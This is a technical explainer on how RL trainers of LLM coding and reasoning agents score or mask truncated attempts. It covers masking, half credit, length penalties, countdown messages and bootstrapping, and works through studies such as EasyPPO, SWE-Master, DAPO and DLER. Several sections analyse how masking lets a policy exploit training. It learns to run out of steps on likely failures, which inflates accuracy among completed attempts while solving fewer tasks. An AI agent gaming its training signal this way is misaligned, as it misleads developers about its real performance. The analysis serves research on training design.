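When truncation counts as a failure, submitting is better than running to the limit by 0.1, the patch's chance of passing. The baseline doesn't affect this comparison because it lowers both advantages equally. With a mask, the baseline lowers only the advantage of submitting, so running to the limit becomes better by 0.275 or 0.5.

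If the agent submits with probability $p$ at this point, the expected gradient on its log-odds of submitting is

$$p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{submit}} - A_{\text{limit}}).$$

For an agent that submits half the time, this is +0.025 when truncation counts as a failure. With a mask, it is −0.069 for a baseline of 0.375 and −0.125 for a baseline of 0.6. The masked updates make submitting less likely, so some other action becomes more likely. For a stuck agent, that action will often be another pointless command.

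Masking discourages any submission whose chance of success is below the baseline, if the alternative is running to the step limit. With a baseline of 0.6, this includes a patch with a 50% chance of passing. The policy can easily learn this exploit because a stuck agent already runs out of steps some of the time.

This is consistent with the positive weight of 0.225 in the first table, which describes what happens when the agent completes more attempts of average quality. If the agent instead withholds only its worst patches, $P$ falls but $m$ rises, and the gain from $m$ outweighs the loss from $P$.

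PPO's critic can make a different prediction at every step. If it recognizes the stuck position and has learned only from completed attempts, it will predict 0.1 there, so submitting has an average advantage of zero. If it also learns from truncated attempts and the agent submits half the time, it will predict 0.05. Submitting then has an average advantage of +0.05, so training correctly favors it, though only slightly. A critic that learns only from completed attempts also misjudges earlier actions. If attempts that would probably fail run out of steps after a certain action, the critic will overestimate how often that action leads to success.

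### Higher accuracy without more successes

If an agent learns to run out of steps whenever it would probably fail, its success rate among completed attempts rises. The table shows three hypothetical stages of such a run, each with 100 attempts.

| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Success among completed | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Most likely failures run out of steps | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 40% |
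| Some likely successes do too | 27 | 3 | 70 | 90% | 27% |

Between the start and the middle row, the agent learns nothing about solving tasks, and in the last row it solves a third fewer. When the baseline comes only from completed attempts, both changes count as improvements in training.

This works only if the agent has some idea of which attempts will fail. If it ran out of steps at random, the success rate among completed attempts would stay at 50%. Coding agents often have evidence that an attempt is failing, such as a test that still fails. In the Skywork experiment described earlier, accuracy also rose among completed responses while falling overall.

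### Masking the policy, the critic or both

In PPO, a trainer can mask truncated attempts when updating the policy, the critic, or both. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditional objective for masking in both updates, then compares the options experimentally.

The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 200 generated programming problems in the style of FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended problems graded on a continuous scale rather than pass or fail. The model had already learned from 347 example solutions by DeepSeek-V3.1. Each batch contained 512 responses, 32 for each of 16 problems, and each response was limited to 32,768 tokens. Only the critic trained for the first 30 steps, so that its predictions would be useful before the policy changed.

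When Zhou and colleagues used no mask, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Masking both updates improved the reward among completed responses, but the truncation rate approached 1 and the overall reward stayed low. Masking only the policy update was the most stable and gave the highest overall reward, although truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

This fits the derivation. A critic trained on truncated responses lowers its predictions as truncation spreads, so completed responses exceed those predictions by more and finishing is reinforced more strongly. A critic trained without them doesn't make this correction. However, the experiment doesn't show why truncation increased. The model may have stopped finishing responses that were likely to fail, or it may have written longer responses because more reasoning helped those that finished in time. The mask would have removed the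 penalty for running over the limit in both cases.

The researchers repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, using the base version of the model, a right-or-wrong reward and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Masking both updates again led to more truncation, and scores fell both in training and on AIME 2024. But this time, masking only the policy update was no better than no mask. Those two runs improved together at first, and then the one with the masked policy update collapsed.

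Keeping truncated responses in the critic's training fixes one problem but does not make PPO stable. Zhou and colleagues ran this version on the programming problems three times with different critic initializations, and two of the runs collapsed.

### The rest of the EasyPPO method

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining collapses to noise in the critic's training. The critic learns from the squared difference between its prediction $V$ and the reward $R$ of a sampled response. For a given problem, the expected squared size of its gradient is proportional to

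$$(V - \mathbb{E}[R])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R).$$

As the critic's predictions improve, the error term shrinks but the variance doesn't, so problems with very uneven rewards come to dominate the critic's updates. Truncation can make this worse, because the same problem may have both high-scoring and unfinished responses.

EasyPPO, the full method, masks only the policy update and makes two changes to the critic's training. It divides each problem's critic loss by the standard deviation of that problem's rewards, with a minimum divisor so that problems with identical rewards don't get enormous weights. It also updates the critic separately on each quarter of the batch. Trainers usually clip very large gradients by scaling them down, so with separate updates, an extreme response reduces the influence only of responses in its own quarter.

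The split is risky without the noise adjustment. A run with one critic update per batch lost performance but recovered, and a run with four collapsed permanently. With the adjustment, both settings kept their gains. None of the three full EasyPPO runs, which used different critic initializations, collapsed.

The main comparison covered the programming problems, AIME 2024 and Search-R1, a task where the agent searches over several turns to answer questions. It included two other PPO variants, neither of which used a mask. HL-Gauss PPO has a critic that predicts a distribution over possible rewards, and VAPO changes how the critic learns and how the trainer computes advantages. The table gives each method's best validation score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

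| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no mask | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, only the policy update masked | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

These scores are peaks, so they don't show the collapses later in training. On Search-R1, ordinary PPO, PPO with the mask and VAPO all fell to nearly zero on each of the seven validation datasets. HL-Gauss PPO also lost much of its performance, while EasyPPO had the highest final score on every dataset. This difference in stability is more impressive than the differences in the table. EasyPPO's lead over ordinary PPO on AIME 2024, for example, is less than half a problem out of 30, and each score comes from a single training run.

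It's also unclear how much EasyPPO needs the mask. On AIME 2024, adding the mask to ordinary PPO lowered the best score by more than three points. Zhou and colleagues report no run that combines their two critic changes with an unmasked policy update, so the critic changes might have been enough on their own.

### From single responses to agents

Zhou and colleagues tested masking both updates only on FrontierCS and AIME, where each task takes a single response. On Search-R1, the only multi-turn task, they compared no mask with masking the policy update alone. The claim that masking both would drive truncation towards 100% in a multi-step agent is therefore an inference.

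Some effect is likely, because the derivation treats the whole trajectory as one action and so applies equally to one response or 100 steps. An agent can also easily avoid finishing by listing another directory or rereading a file. But the exact result holds only for a baseline that is the same throughout the trajectory, and Zhou and colleagues note that it need not hold with a critic that makes a prediction at every token. Masking also doesn't always ruin an agent, since Mini-o3's visual search agent was trained with a mask and still got more accurate as its turn limit rose.

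*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when its coding agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, exceeded the context limit, it was often stuck in a repetitive loop. Discarding these attempts removes examples that could teach the agent not to loop, and the paper warns that loops can then become more frequent. It gives no curve comparing runs with and without the mask, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect. *SWE-Master* also reports a collapse under masking.

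### The case against excluding attempts

The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze argues forcefully against masking in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, calling it "the absence of pressure". In kalomaze's view, a trainer who dislikes long responses should give them lower rewards than short ones, because leaving them out of the loss gives the policy no reason to avoid them.

kalomaze's other main objection is that masking makes training differ from use. When people use a model, nobody removes the responses that ran too long before judging it. A user who waits for an answer and gets none has experienced a failure. A policy that does well only on the attempts that survive the mask may therefore disappoint in practice. The problem is probably worst on hard tasks, where good reasoning tends to take longer and the mask removes more of the attempts.

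For this reason, kalomaze disputes the suggestion in verl's documentation that DAPO's filter overlaps with its gradual length penalty. The penalty gives a long correct response a lower reward than a short correct one, so the policy learns to prefer the short one. The filter makes no such comparison, so it may shorten responses in some runs but isn't guaranteed to. According to kalomaze, many public implementations of DAPO keep the filter and leave out the penalty.

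The essay also criticizes DAPO for computing the baseline before applying the mask. The baseline then includes responses that the update ignores, which kalomaze considers a second source of bias. This objection is weaker because the derivation shows that including truncated responses preserves some push towards completion. In Skywork's experiment, overall accuracy also rose with this order and fell when the mask came first. This order still biases the update compared with using no mask, but removing truncated responses from the baseline as well makes the bias worse.

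### What happened in Open-R1

kalomaze's main example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project to reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models in public. The project's log, lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, describes a series of runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. It also proposed adding `mask_truncated_completions` to TRL, the setting that later stalled Verma's run.

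Masking unfinished responses seemed to help at first. Updating the policy four times on each batch had been unstable, and the mask made it mostly stable. But some responses still ran on without end and received no reward. In one example, the model began a sensible argument about colored teacups, then produced a long string of unrelated words. The conclusion in the log was still that filtering was essential to stability.

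Another difficulty then appeared in a run with filtering on about 20,000 problems. The training reward kept rising, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, improved and then fell. This would be expected if the mask had made training differ from use, and kalomaze presents it as a warning.

However, lewtun had other explanations. The training problems might have been too easy or too unlike the test problems. Removing the easier ones reduced the decline, and switching to DAPO's dataset improved the training metrics and the test scores together. The log has no record of the filter being turned off for these runs. If it stayed on, masking alone can't explain the decline.

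The project later attributed the decline to small batches, according to a passage that kalomaze quotes. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 problems reportedly solved it. kalomaze finds the plots less reassuring, because the AIME 2024 score for the largest batch also appeared to be falling, but concedes that there are too many confounding variables to prove that masking was responsible. A matching run without the mask, tested on the same benchmarks, would have been much stronger evidence.

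### What the penalty gets wrong

Yu and colleagues originally filtered out truncated samples because counting truncation as failure can penalize sound reasoning, and this is the best reply to kalomaze. The resulting pressure to finish can make the policy's work worse.

Skywork's main run, which had no mask, may be an example. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mostly because truncation fell sharply. Accuracy among completed responses also fell sharply over that period and only later began to recover. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* explains this with the product $Pm$ from the derivation. Training can raise $Pm$ by raising either $P$, the chance that a response finishes, or $m$, the accuracy of completed responses, and it raised $P$ first. Some of the fall in $m$ may be harmless, because responses to harder problems would lower the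 average once they started to finish in time.

In this case, the penalty caused no visible lasting damage. By the end of training at the short limit, when the model was allowed up to 32,000 tokens, its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with about the same accuracy on AIME 2024. When the project raised the training limit, both length and accuracy increased. But a model that learns to cut its responses short may not always recover so easily, and the repeated collapses in Zhou and colleagues' unmasked programming run show that keeping every truncated response in the update isn't necessarily stable either.

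kalomaze's argument about use also works in both directions. If the step limit is lower in training than in use, as it was for Tang and colleagues, counting truncated attempts as failures makes training differ from use as well. The argument is strongest when the two limits are the same.

The other part of the reply is that a mask does little harm if it rarely applies. kalomaze accepts that if a length penalty eliminates overlong responses, the mask eventually has nothing to remove. But the penalty might be too weak to do that, or the policy might shorten its responses only on easy problems.

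Zhou and colleagues give a bound on the harm. For a fixed baseline, averaging over completed attempts instead of all attempts changes the expected gradient by at most

$$2\,\Gamma\,(1-P),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest contribution that any single attempt can make. If 2% of attempts are truncated, the change is at most 4% of $\Gamma$.

The bound applies to one task and one update, so a low average truncation rate can be misleading. If the hardest 5% of tasks have a truncation rate of 40% and the rest have none, the average is 2%, but the mask could seriously distort learning on those hard tasks. Small changes can also add up over hundreds of updates. If the baseline excludes truncated attempts, there is no push towards completion to stop the truncation rate from gradually rising.

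Masking is also harder to justify when truncation is rare, because filtering helped most at the tightest limit Liu and colleagues tested. But a tight limit makes $1-P$ large, so the bound is least reassuring there.

### Masking only some truncated attempts

A trainer can also mask a random share of truncated attempts and penalize the rest. If each has a probability $\rho$ of being masked and the baseline includes them all, the weight on $\nabla_\theta P$ becomes

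$$(1-\rho P)(m-u).$$

With 10% truncation, masking every truncated attempt leaves a tenth of the normal push towards completion. Masking 30% of them leaves 73%.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective form of masking on programming problems that the model answered in a single response. Among responses that reached the token limit, it masked a random share of those that the grader hadn't found incorrect and whose last 128 tokens differed from the 128 before them. Obvious repetition therefore still received a penalty.

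Masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then decline. The selective mask was more stable and ended with higher performance than either full masking or no mask, although Li and colleagues show this only as curves. Higher masking rates also pushed the average response length closer to the limit and made the responses less varied.

With a masking rate of 30%, responses grew about as fast as with full masking. This doesn't fit the formula well, because most of the push towards completion should have remained. Longer answers may have been useful on these problems, so a small reduction in the penalty could have been enough to let responses grow. A trainer therefore can't assume that the effect of masking is proportional to the masking rate.

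## Scoring truncated trajectories instead of masking them

A trainer who keeps truncated trajectories in the update has to choose a reward for them. If the agent wrote a passing patch but hadn't submitted it, full credit also reinforces whatever the agent did after the fix, and a reward of zero penalizes correct work. Researchers have tried giving partial credit, penalizing length before the limit, changing how they compute advantages from rewards, and telling the agent how much of its budget remains.

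### Half credit for unsubmitted patches

When a limit ends an attempt in *SWE-Master*, the system submits the current state of the code on the agent's behalf and runs the tests. If $r$ is 1 when they pass and 0 when they don't, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submitted,} \\ \alpha\, r & \text{if a limit ended the attempt,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The trainer masks an attempt only if a container or server failed.

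Each batch contained 32 problems, with four attempts at each. An attempt could use up to 150 turns, 108K tokens of context and 5,400 seconds. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens. The agent kept writing and revising unit tests without submitting anything, because it had low confidence in its patch or had written overly strict tests.

In the running example, the eight rewards add up to 3.5, so the baseline is 0.4375.

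| Attempts | How they ended | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Submitted, passes the tests | 1 | +0.5625 |
| 4, 5 | Submitted, fails the tests | 0 | −0.4375 |
| 6 | Truncated, passes the tests | 0.5 | +0.0625 |
| 7, 8 | Truncated, fails the tests | 0 | −0.4375 |

*SWE-Master* compares each attempt with the mean of the others, which would multiply these advantages by 8/7 without changing their signs.

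Attempt 6 has a small positive advantage only because the group's mean is below 0.5. If attempt 4 had also passed, the mean would be 0.5625 and attempt 6 would have an advantage of −0.0625. If attempt 6 were the only one of the eight with a passing patch, its advantage would be +0.4375. The rule therefore reinforces unsubmitted successes on hard tasks, where there are few other successes to learn from, and discourages them on easy tasks.

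Half credit removes the main exploit that masking creates. A stuck agent whose patch has a 10% chance of passing earns 0.1 on average by submitting it and 0.05 by running to the limit with the same patch. Running to the limit earns more reward on average only if the extra work more than doubles the patch's chance of passing, which is impossible if that chance already exceeds 50%.

However, accidental passes like those that worried DeepSWE's developers still earn half credit, and on a hard task the update reinforces them. The agent can also avoid the penalty by submitting on its last turn, as it can with *Maco-RL*'s smaller discount. *SWE-Master* reports results only for $\alpha = 0.5$, and *Maco-RL* used 0.8, so there is little evidence on what the discount should be.

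### The comparison with masking

*SWE-Master* also tested DeepSWE's rule, which it describes as giving truncated attempts zero reward and masking their loss. Under that rule, the average reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed. With forced submission and half credit, the reward rose steadily and attempts grew longer, which slowed training slightly. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with half credit resolved 61.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 57.8% before reinforcement learning.

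Together AI had found the opposite, that masking prevents or delays collapse. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to the starting models and the data. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without demonstrations of coding agents, and it trained on R2E-Gym, a relatively easy set of tasks. *SWE-Master*'s model had first learned from about 60,000 examples, many of them long, and its tasks were harder and more varied.

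This explanation is plausible but untested. The demonstrations can't be the whole cause, because Mini-o3's visual search agent also learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and masking worked well there. Testing the explanation would require training both kinds of starting model on the same tasks, with and without the mask.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since half credit alters the reward for truncated attempts and removing the mask lets that reward affect the policy directly. To isolate the mask's effect, the developers would need a run that gave truncated attempts zero reward but kept them in the update. *SWE-Master* attributes a decline in training that ended in collapse to zero rewards, but doesn't say clearly whether that run used the mask. If it had no mask, the partial credit mattered more than removing the mask.

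The formulas for the push towards completion show roughly how much the rules differ. At the start of training, the average reward was 0.35, about 20% of attempts were truncated, and 24.3% of truncated attempts had correct patches. If these figures all describe the same stage of training, completed attempts averaged about 0.41 and truncated ones, with half credit for correct patches, about 0.12. The weight on finishing more attempts is then 0.29 with half credit. With the mask, it is 0.08 if the baseline includes truncated attempts as zeros and 0 if it leaves them out.

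The collapse may have had a cause other than a weak push towards completion. If a weak push had made the masked agent run out of steps more and more often, its attempts should have grown longer. But *SWE-Master* presents longer attempts as an advantage of half credit over masking, which suggests that the masked agent's attempts did not lengthen in the same way.

### Penalties that begin before the limit

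A length penalty gives the policy a reason to finish before the limit cuts it off. *DAPO* calls its version soft overlong punishment. For a response of $\ell$ tokens, a maximum of $L$ and a penalty zone covering the last $Z$ tokens, the amount added to the reward is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le L - Z, \\[2pt] -\dfrac{\ell - (L-Z)}{Z} & \text{if } L - Z < \ell \le L, \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } \ell > L. \end{cases}$$

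*DAPO* sets $L$ to 20,480 and $Z$ to 4,096, so the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and loses 0.5. Since *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, this response earns 0.5 if correct and −1.5 if wrong. A truncated response without an answer earns −2. Even with the penalty, a correct answer earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so a correct answer always scores higher.

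Running to the limit is therefore the worst outcome, but the penalty also encourages guessing. Inside the zone, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.24. A correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, so those tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points.

The penalty could also reward wrong answers for being short. If every answer in a group is wrong and some are in the penalty zone, the shorter ones have positive advantages. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong. Swift's documentation describes skipping only groups with identical rewards. That rule would keep an all-wrong group like this one, because the length penalties make its rewards differ.

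*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to steps. With a maximum of $T$ steps, an attempt that takes $n \ge 10$ steps loses

$$\frac{n - 10}{T - 10}.$$

The maximum was 40 steps in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. This penalty covered three quarters of the allowed steps in the first stage and seven eighths in the second, whereas *DAPO*'s covers only the last fifth of the allowed length. A passing patch submitted at step 25 earned 0.5 in the first stage and about 0.79 in the second.

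The paper used a reward of 1 for a passing patch and 0 for a failing one, before the penalty. In the first stage, the penalty reduced the reward for a correct patch at step 40 to 0, the same as for a wrong patch submitted within 10 steps. A group containing only these slow successes and quick failures would provide no learning signal. Each additional step reduced the reward by 1/30, so three more steps were worthwhile only if they raised the patch's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points.

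The researchers warn that masking can make loops more frequent. They also argue that hand-made rules for discarding attempts can break the assumption that the training data come from the policy being trained.

The paper also acknowledges that a pass/fail reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when the patch is unlikely to work. The step penalty probably strengthens this incentive, because a quick failure now gets a higher reward than a slow one. The paper suggests training the agent to estimate its confidence, so that it can decline to submit or use more compute on the task.

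The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.5% before reinforcement learning to 35.7% after the first stage and 39.0% after the second. Attempts grew longer in the second stage despite the penalty, which isn't surprising because the maximum length had doubled and the penalty per step had fallen by more than half. The paper reports no run without the penalty, so these results don't show whether it helped. When Yang and colleagues tried an additive length penalty while developing T1, the number of turns grew without bound.

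### Keeping the zero and changing the optimizer

*DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) argues that the simplest penalty for truncation, a reward of zero, works well if the trainer fixes problems in other parts of the optimization. The paper aims to shorten reasoning models' responses without losing accuracy. Its main experiments limited DeepSeek-R1-7B, which had averaged 7,747 tokens across five sets of mathematics problems, to 4,000 tokens.

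Their first change concerns GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of 16 is correct and finishes in time, its advantage after division is about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. A tight limit makes such lopsided groups common, and whether the one response finished in time may have been partly luck. DLER subtracts the group's mean as usual, then normalizes over the whole batch:

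$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(R), \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}.$$

If every group uses the same divisor, the lone success's advantage is only about 1.9 times that of a success in the evenly split group.

As evidence that truncation adds noise, the paper measured the variance of the advantages before training, using 16 responses to each of 512 questions.

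| Token limit | Average variance of the advantages |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.32 |
| 12,000 | 0.30 |
| 16,000 | 0.29 |

These figures are hard to interpret. They can't be the variance of the raw rewards, because the variance of 16 rewards of 0 or 1 can't exceed about 0.27. If they were calculated after GRPO divided the rewards by their group's standard deviation, every group with mixed results would have a variance of 1 and the rest would have 0. The figures would then be the share of groups with mixed results, and a higher value would mean more groups to learn from rather than more noise.

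The training comparison is stronger evidence. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses got shorter. With batch-wise normalization, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar response length.

This still didn't restore the original accuracy, so Liu, Dong and colleagues also raised the upper clipping limit. Clipping had been suppressing updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a new line of reasoning. Raising the limit stopped entropy from collapsing.

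Their last change was to replace groups in which every response received the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half the groups contained only zeros, mostly because all 16 responses had overrun the limit. Later, about 40% contained only successes, typically short answers to easy questions. Without this change, the model's responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When the same model was trained with it, responses first shortened and then grew closer to the limit.

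The table shows the results of the full method. Liu, Dong and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens in evaluation, so the responses are shorter because the models learned to write less, not because a limit cut them off. The Nemotron model trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens.

| Starting model | Average tokens, before → after | AIME 2024 accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 29.8% → 34.4% |
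| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 5,996 → 2,735 | 66.4% → 63.5% |

The two DeepSeek models lost no accuracy, but Nemotron did. The researchers attribute Nemotron's loss to public training data that was too easy for a strong model, and they restored its accuracy by merging the trained model's largest weight changes into the original model.

They also tried three more elaborate length penalties with the same optimizer. These shifted the balance between accuracy and length but didn't improve on the best combinations of the two. Plain truncation also took less compute, because each response could stop at the limit, while two of the other penalties needed full-length responses.

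If truncated attempts score zero, a model can't avoid a penalty by running to the limit. It still has an incentive to answer too early, but DLER reduces this by replacing the easy groups that favor very short answers. The method may not transfer to agents. The DeepSeek models wrote far more than they needed to, so their answers could get shorter without skipping useful work, but a coding agent may need 110 steps to read the files, make the change and test it. Replacing groups that contain only truncated attempts also takes much longer when each attempt lasts an hour instead of 4,000 tokens. The experiments don't include a masked run, so they show that a penalty can work at a tight limit, but not that it works better than masking.

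### Telling the agent how many steps remain

A trainer can also reduce truncation by telling the agent how close the limit is. After every turn, *SWE-Master* adds the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining to the environment's reply. An agent told that it has three steps left can submit a patch it would otherwise lose.

*SWE-Master* doesn't test the message separately. It cites *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which added a similar message to web search agents without any training. Each agent could use its search and browsing tools up to 100 times each. With the message, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

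The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Message | Uses allowed per tool | Accuracy | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 |

An agent with the message and a limit of 10 uses per tool did about as well as one without the message and a limit of 100. But avoiding truncation can't explain much of the benefit at the highest limit, because the agent without the message usually stopped long before reaching it, averaging only 14 searches out of 100. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that such agents gave up or settled for an answer without taking into account how much of their budget was left. The message also included advice on using tools at different budget levels, so the count alone may not have produced the whole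 gain.

*W&D* (2026), a paper on search agents that call several tools at once, gives the agent a countdown and, at the turn limit, a final message that makes it answer from what it has found. This works like forced submission for tasks with no files to test. It guarantees an answer to grade, but if it were used in training with ordinary rewards, a lucky guess at the limit would earn full credit.

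A countdown can also mislead an agent that faces several limits. *SWE-Master*'s message counts only turns. Together AI's attempts averaged 750 tokens per step, a rate that would fill a 108K context at around step 144. An agent that planned to submit on turn 150 would then run out of tokens with six turns apparently left.

### Training with budgets that vary

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to use these messages. Each attempt had a randomly chosen budget of steps, tokens or tool calls, and the agent saw how much remained at every turn. Most of the training rules let the agent exceed the budget, up to a separate maximum number of turns. The trainer could then see how an over-budget attempt ended instead of having to judge unfinished work.

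The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where agents complete requests by writing Python code. They compared 11 training objectives, and the table describes five of them. An attempt that stays within budget earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. All five objectives, including Dual and Gate-Neg, apply their penalties only to attempts that exceed the budget.

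| Objective | Success over budget | Failure over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | Can't occur, because the attempt ends at the budget | Can't occur |
| Gate | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Falls gradually from 1 as overspending grows | Falls gradually from 0 |
| Dual | 1 minus a penalty of up to 1 | 0 minus the same penalty |

Dual's penalty has two parts, each worth up to 0.5. One depends on how often the agent has been exceeding that particular budget, and the other on how far the current attempt went over it.

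Even with the countdown, the untrained models struggled to succeed within the budget, and training on task success alone helped less than training with the strongest overspending penalties. The trained agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. This addresses a weakness of training with a fixed limit, which can teach an agent to submit at step 59 even when the limit is different.

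No objective was best at everything. Gate-Neg generally made agents stay within the budget most reliably, as its incentives would suggest. Going over budget incurs a penalty of 1 even if the agent then succeeds, so an agent that is unlikely to finish in time does better by giving up. Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest rate of success within a given budget. Its reward still differs between successes and failures after the budget runs out, so the agent can learn to solve a task before it learns to do so within the budget. Dual had the smallest average gap to the best method at each budget.

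Small differences between the objectives may not be reliable, because all methods in a given setting used the same single random seed. Letting agents overspend also uses more compute than stopping them at the budget. Some attempts will still reach the higher maximum, and the trainer needs a rule for scoring those.

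## Credit assignment when an episode is cut off

Suppose attempt 7 in the running example found the bug by step 30, then repeated the same failing edit until step 100. If the trainer counts it as a failure, GRPO gives all 100 steps an advantage of −0.375, so the update discourages both the search that found the bug and the loop that followed. If the trainer masks the attempt, the update leaves out both. Ideally, training would reinforce the first 30 steps and discourage the other 70.

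Credit assignment means working out which actions contributed to the reward. It is difficult whenever one final reward covers a hundred steps, and truncation makes it harder. When a coding agent is cut off at step 100, there is no submitted patch to show where its early steps led, and the attempt might have succeeded at step 103.

### When the limit is part of the task

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* treats a cutoff in one of two ways, depending on why the limit exists. If the agent will face the same limit in use, running out of time ends the task, and nothing after it has any value. The agent and its critic then need to know how much time remains, which the paper calls time-awareness. Messages that count down the agent's budget give a language model this information.

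Without that information, a critic confuses situations that look the same but have different prospects. An agent with an untested patch might have a 60% chance of success with 50 steps left and a 10% chance with two. A critic that sees the two situations equally often and can't distinguish them will predict 35% for both. With $k$ steps remaining before an action, a time-aware critic learns from the target

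$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, for any reason,} \\ r + \gamma V(s', k-1) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the situation after it, and the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count.

The researchers trained PPO agents on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two versions often did equally well at first, but the agents without the input later stopped improving on some tasks, because better agents reached the limit more often and received inconsistent returns from similar situations. With $\gamma = 1$, the agents without the input often got drastically worse during training, while those with it did much better.

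Some trainers set a limit because they want shorter attempts. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit between rounds of training. Giving those responses credit for what they might have achieved past the limit would undermine the goal of shortening them.

### When the limit exists only for training

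If the agent can work for longer in use, the trainer should bootstrap from the critic's prediction at the cutoff. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* calls this partial-episode bootstrapping, and the target becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended,} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.} \end{cases}$$

The difference can reverse the sign of the update. Suppose a critic predicts a 40% chance of success at the start of attempt 6, 60% just before step 100 and 70% after it. The agent has submitted nothing, so $r = 0$, and there is no discounting. PPO usually computes advantages from the critic's one-step errors,

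$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much later errors count. If $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each step's advantage is the final value minus the prediction before that step.

| | Limit treated as the end of the task | Bootstrapping at the limit |
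|---|---|---|
| Value at the cutoff | 0 | 0.7 |
| Advantage of step 100 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Advantage of step 1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

The two answers lead to different behavior in a small grid world from the paper. The agent could earn 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite one, lost 1 for each move, and had three steps. An agent that treated the limit as the end but couldn't see the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't reach it in time. A time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed still. With bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the larger reward from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy without a time limit.

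Bootstrapping also let agents learn from short episodes to perform tasks for much longer. The Hopper robot, trained in episodes of 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than one trained with ordinary PPO.

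These tasks gave rewards along the way, so the critic could learn from short episodes what a good position was worth. A coding agent gets its reward at the end, so if no attempt at a hard task finishes within the limit, the critic has no successes on that task to learn from and must rely on what it learned from easier ones. The paper acknowledges that bootstrapping requires reliable predictions.

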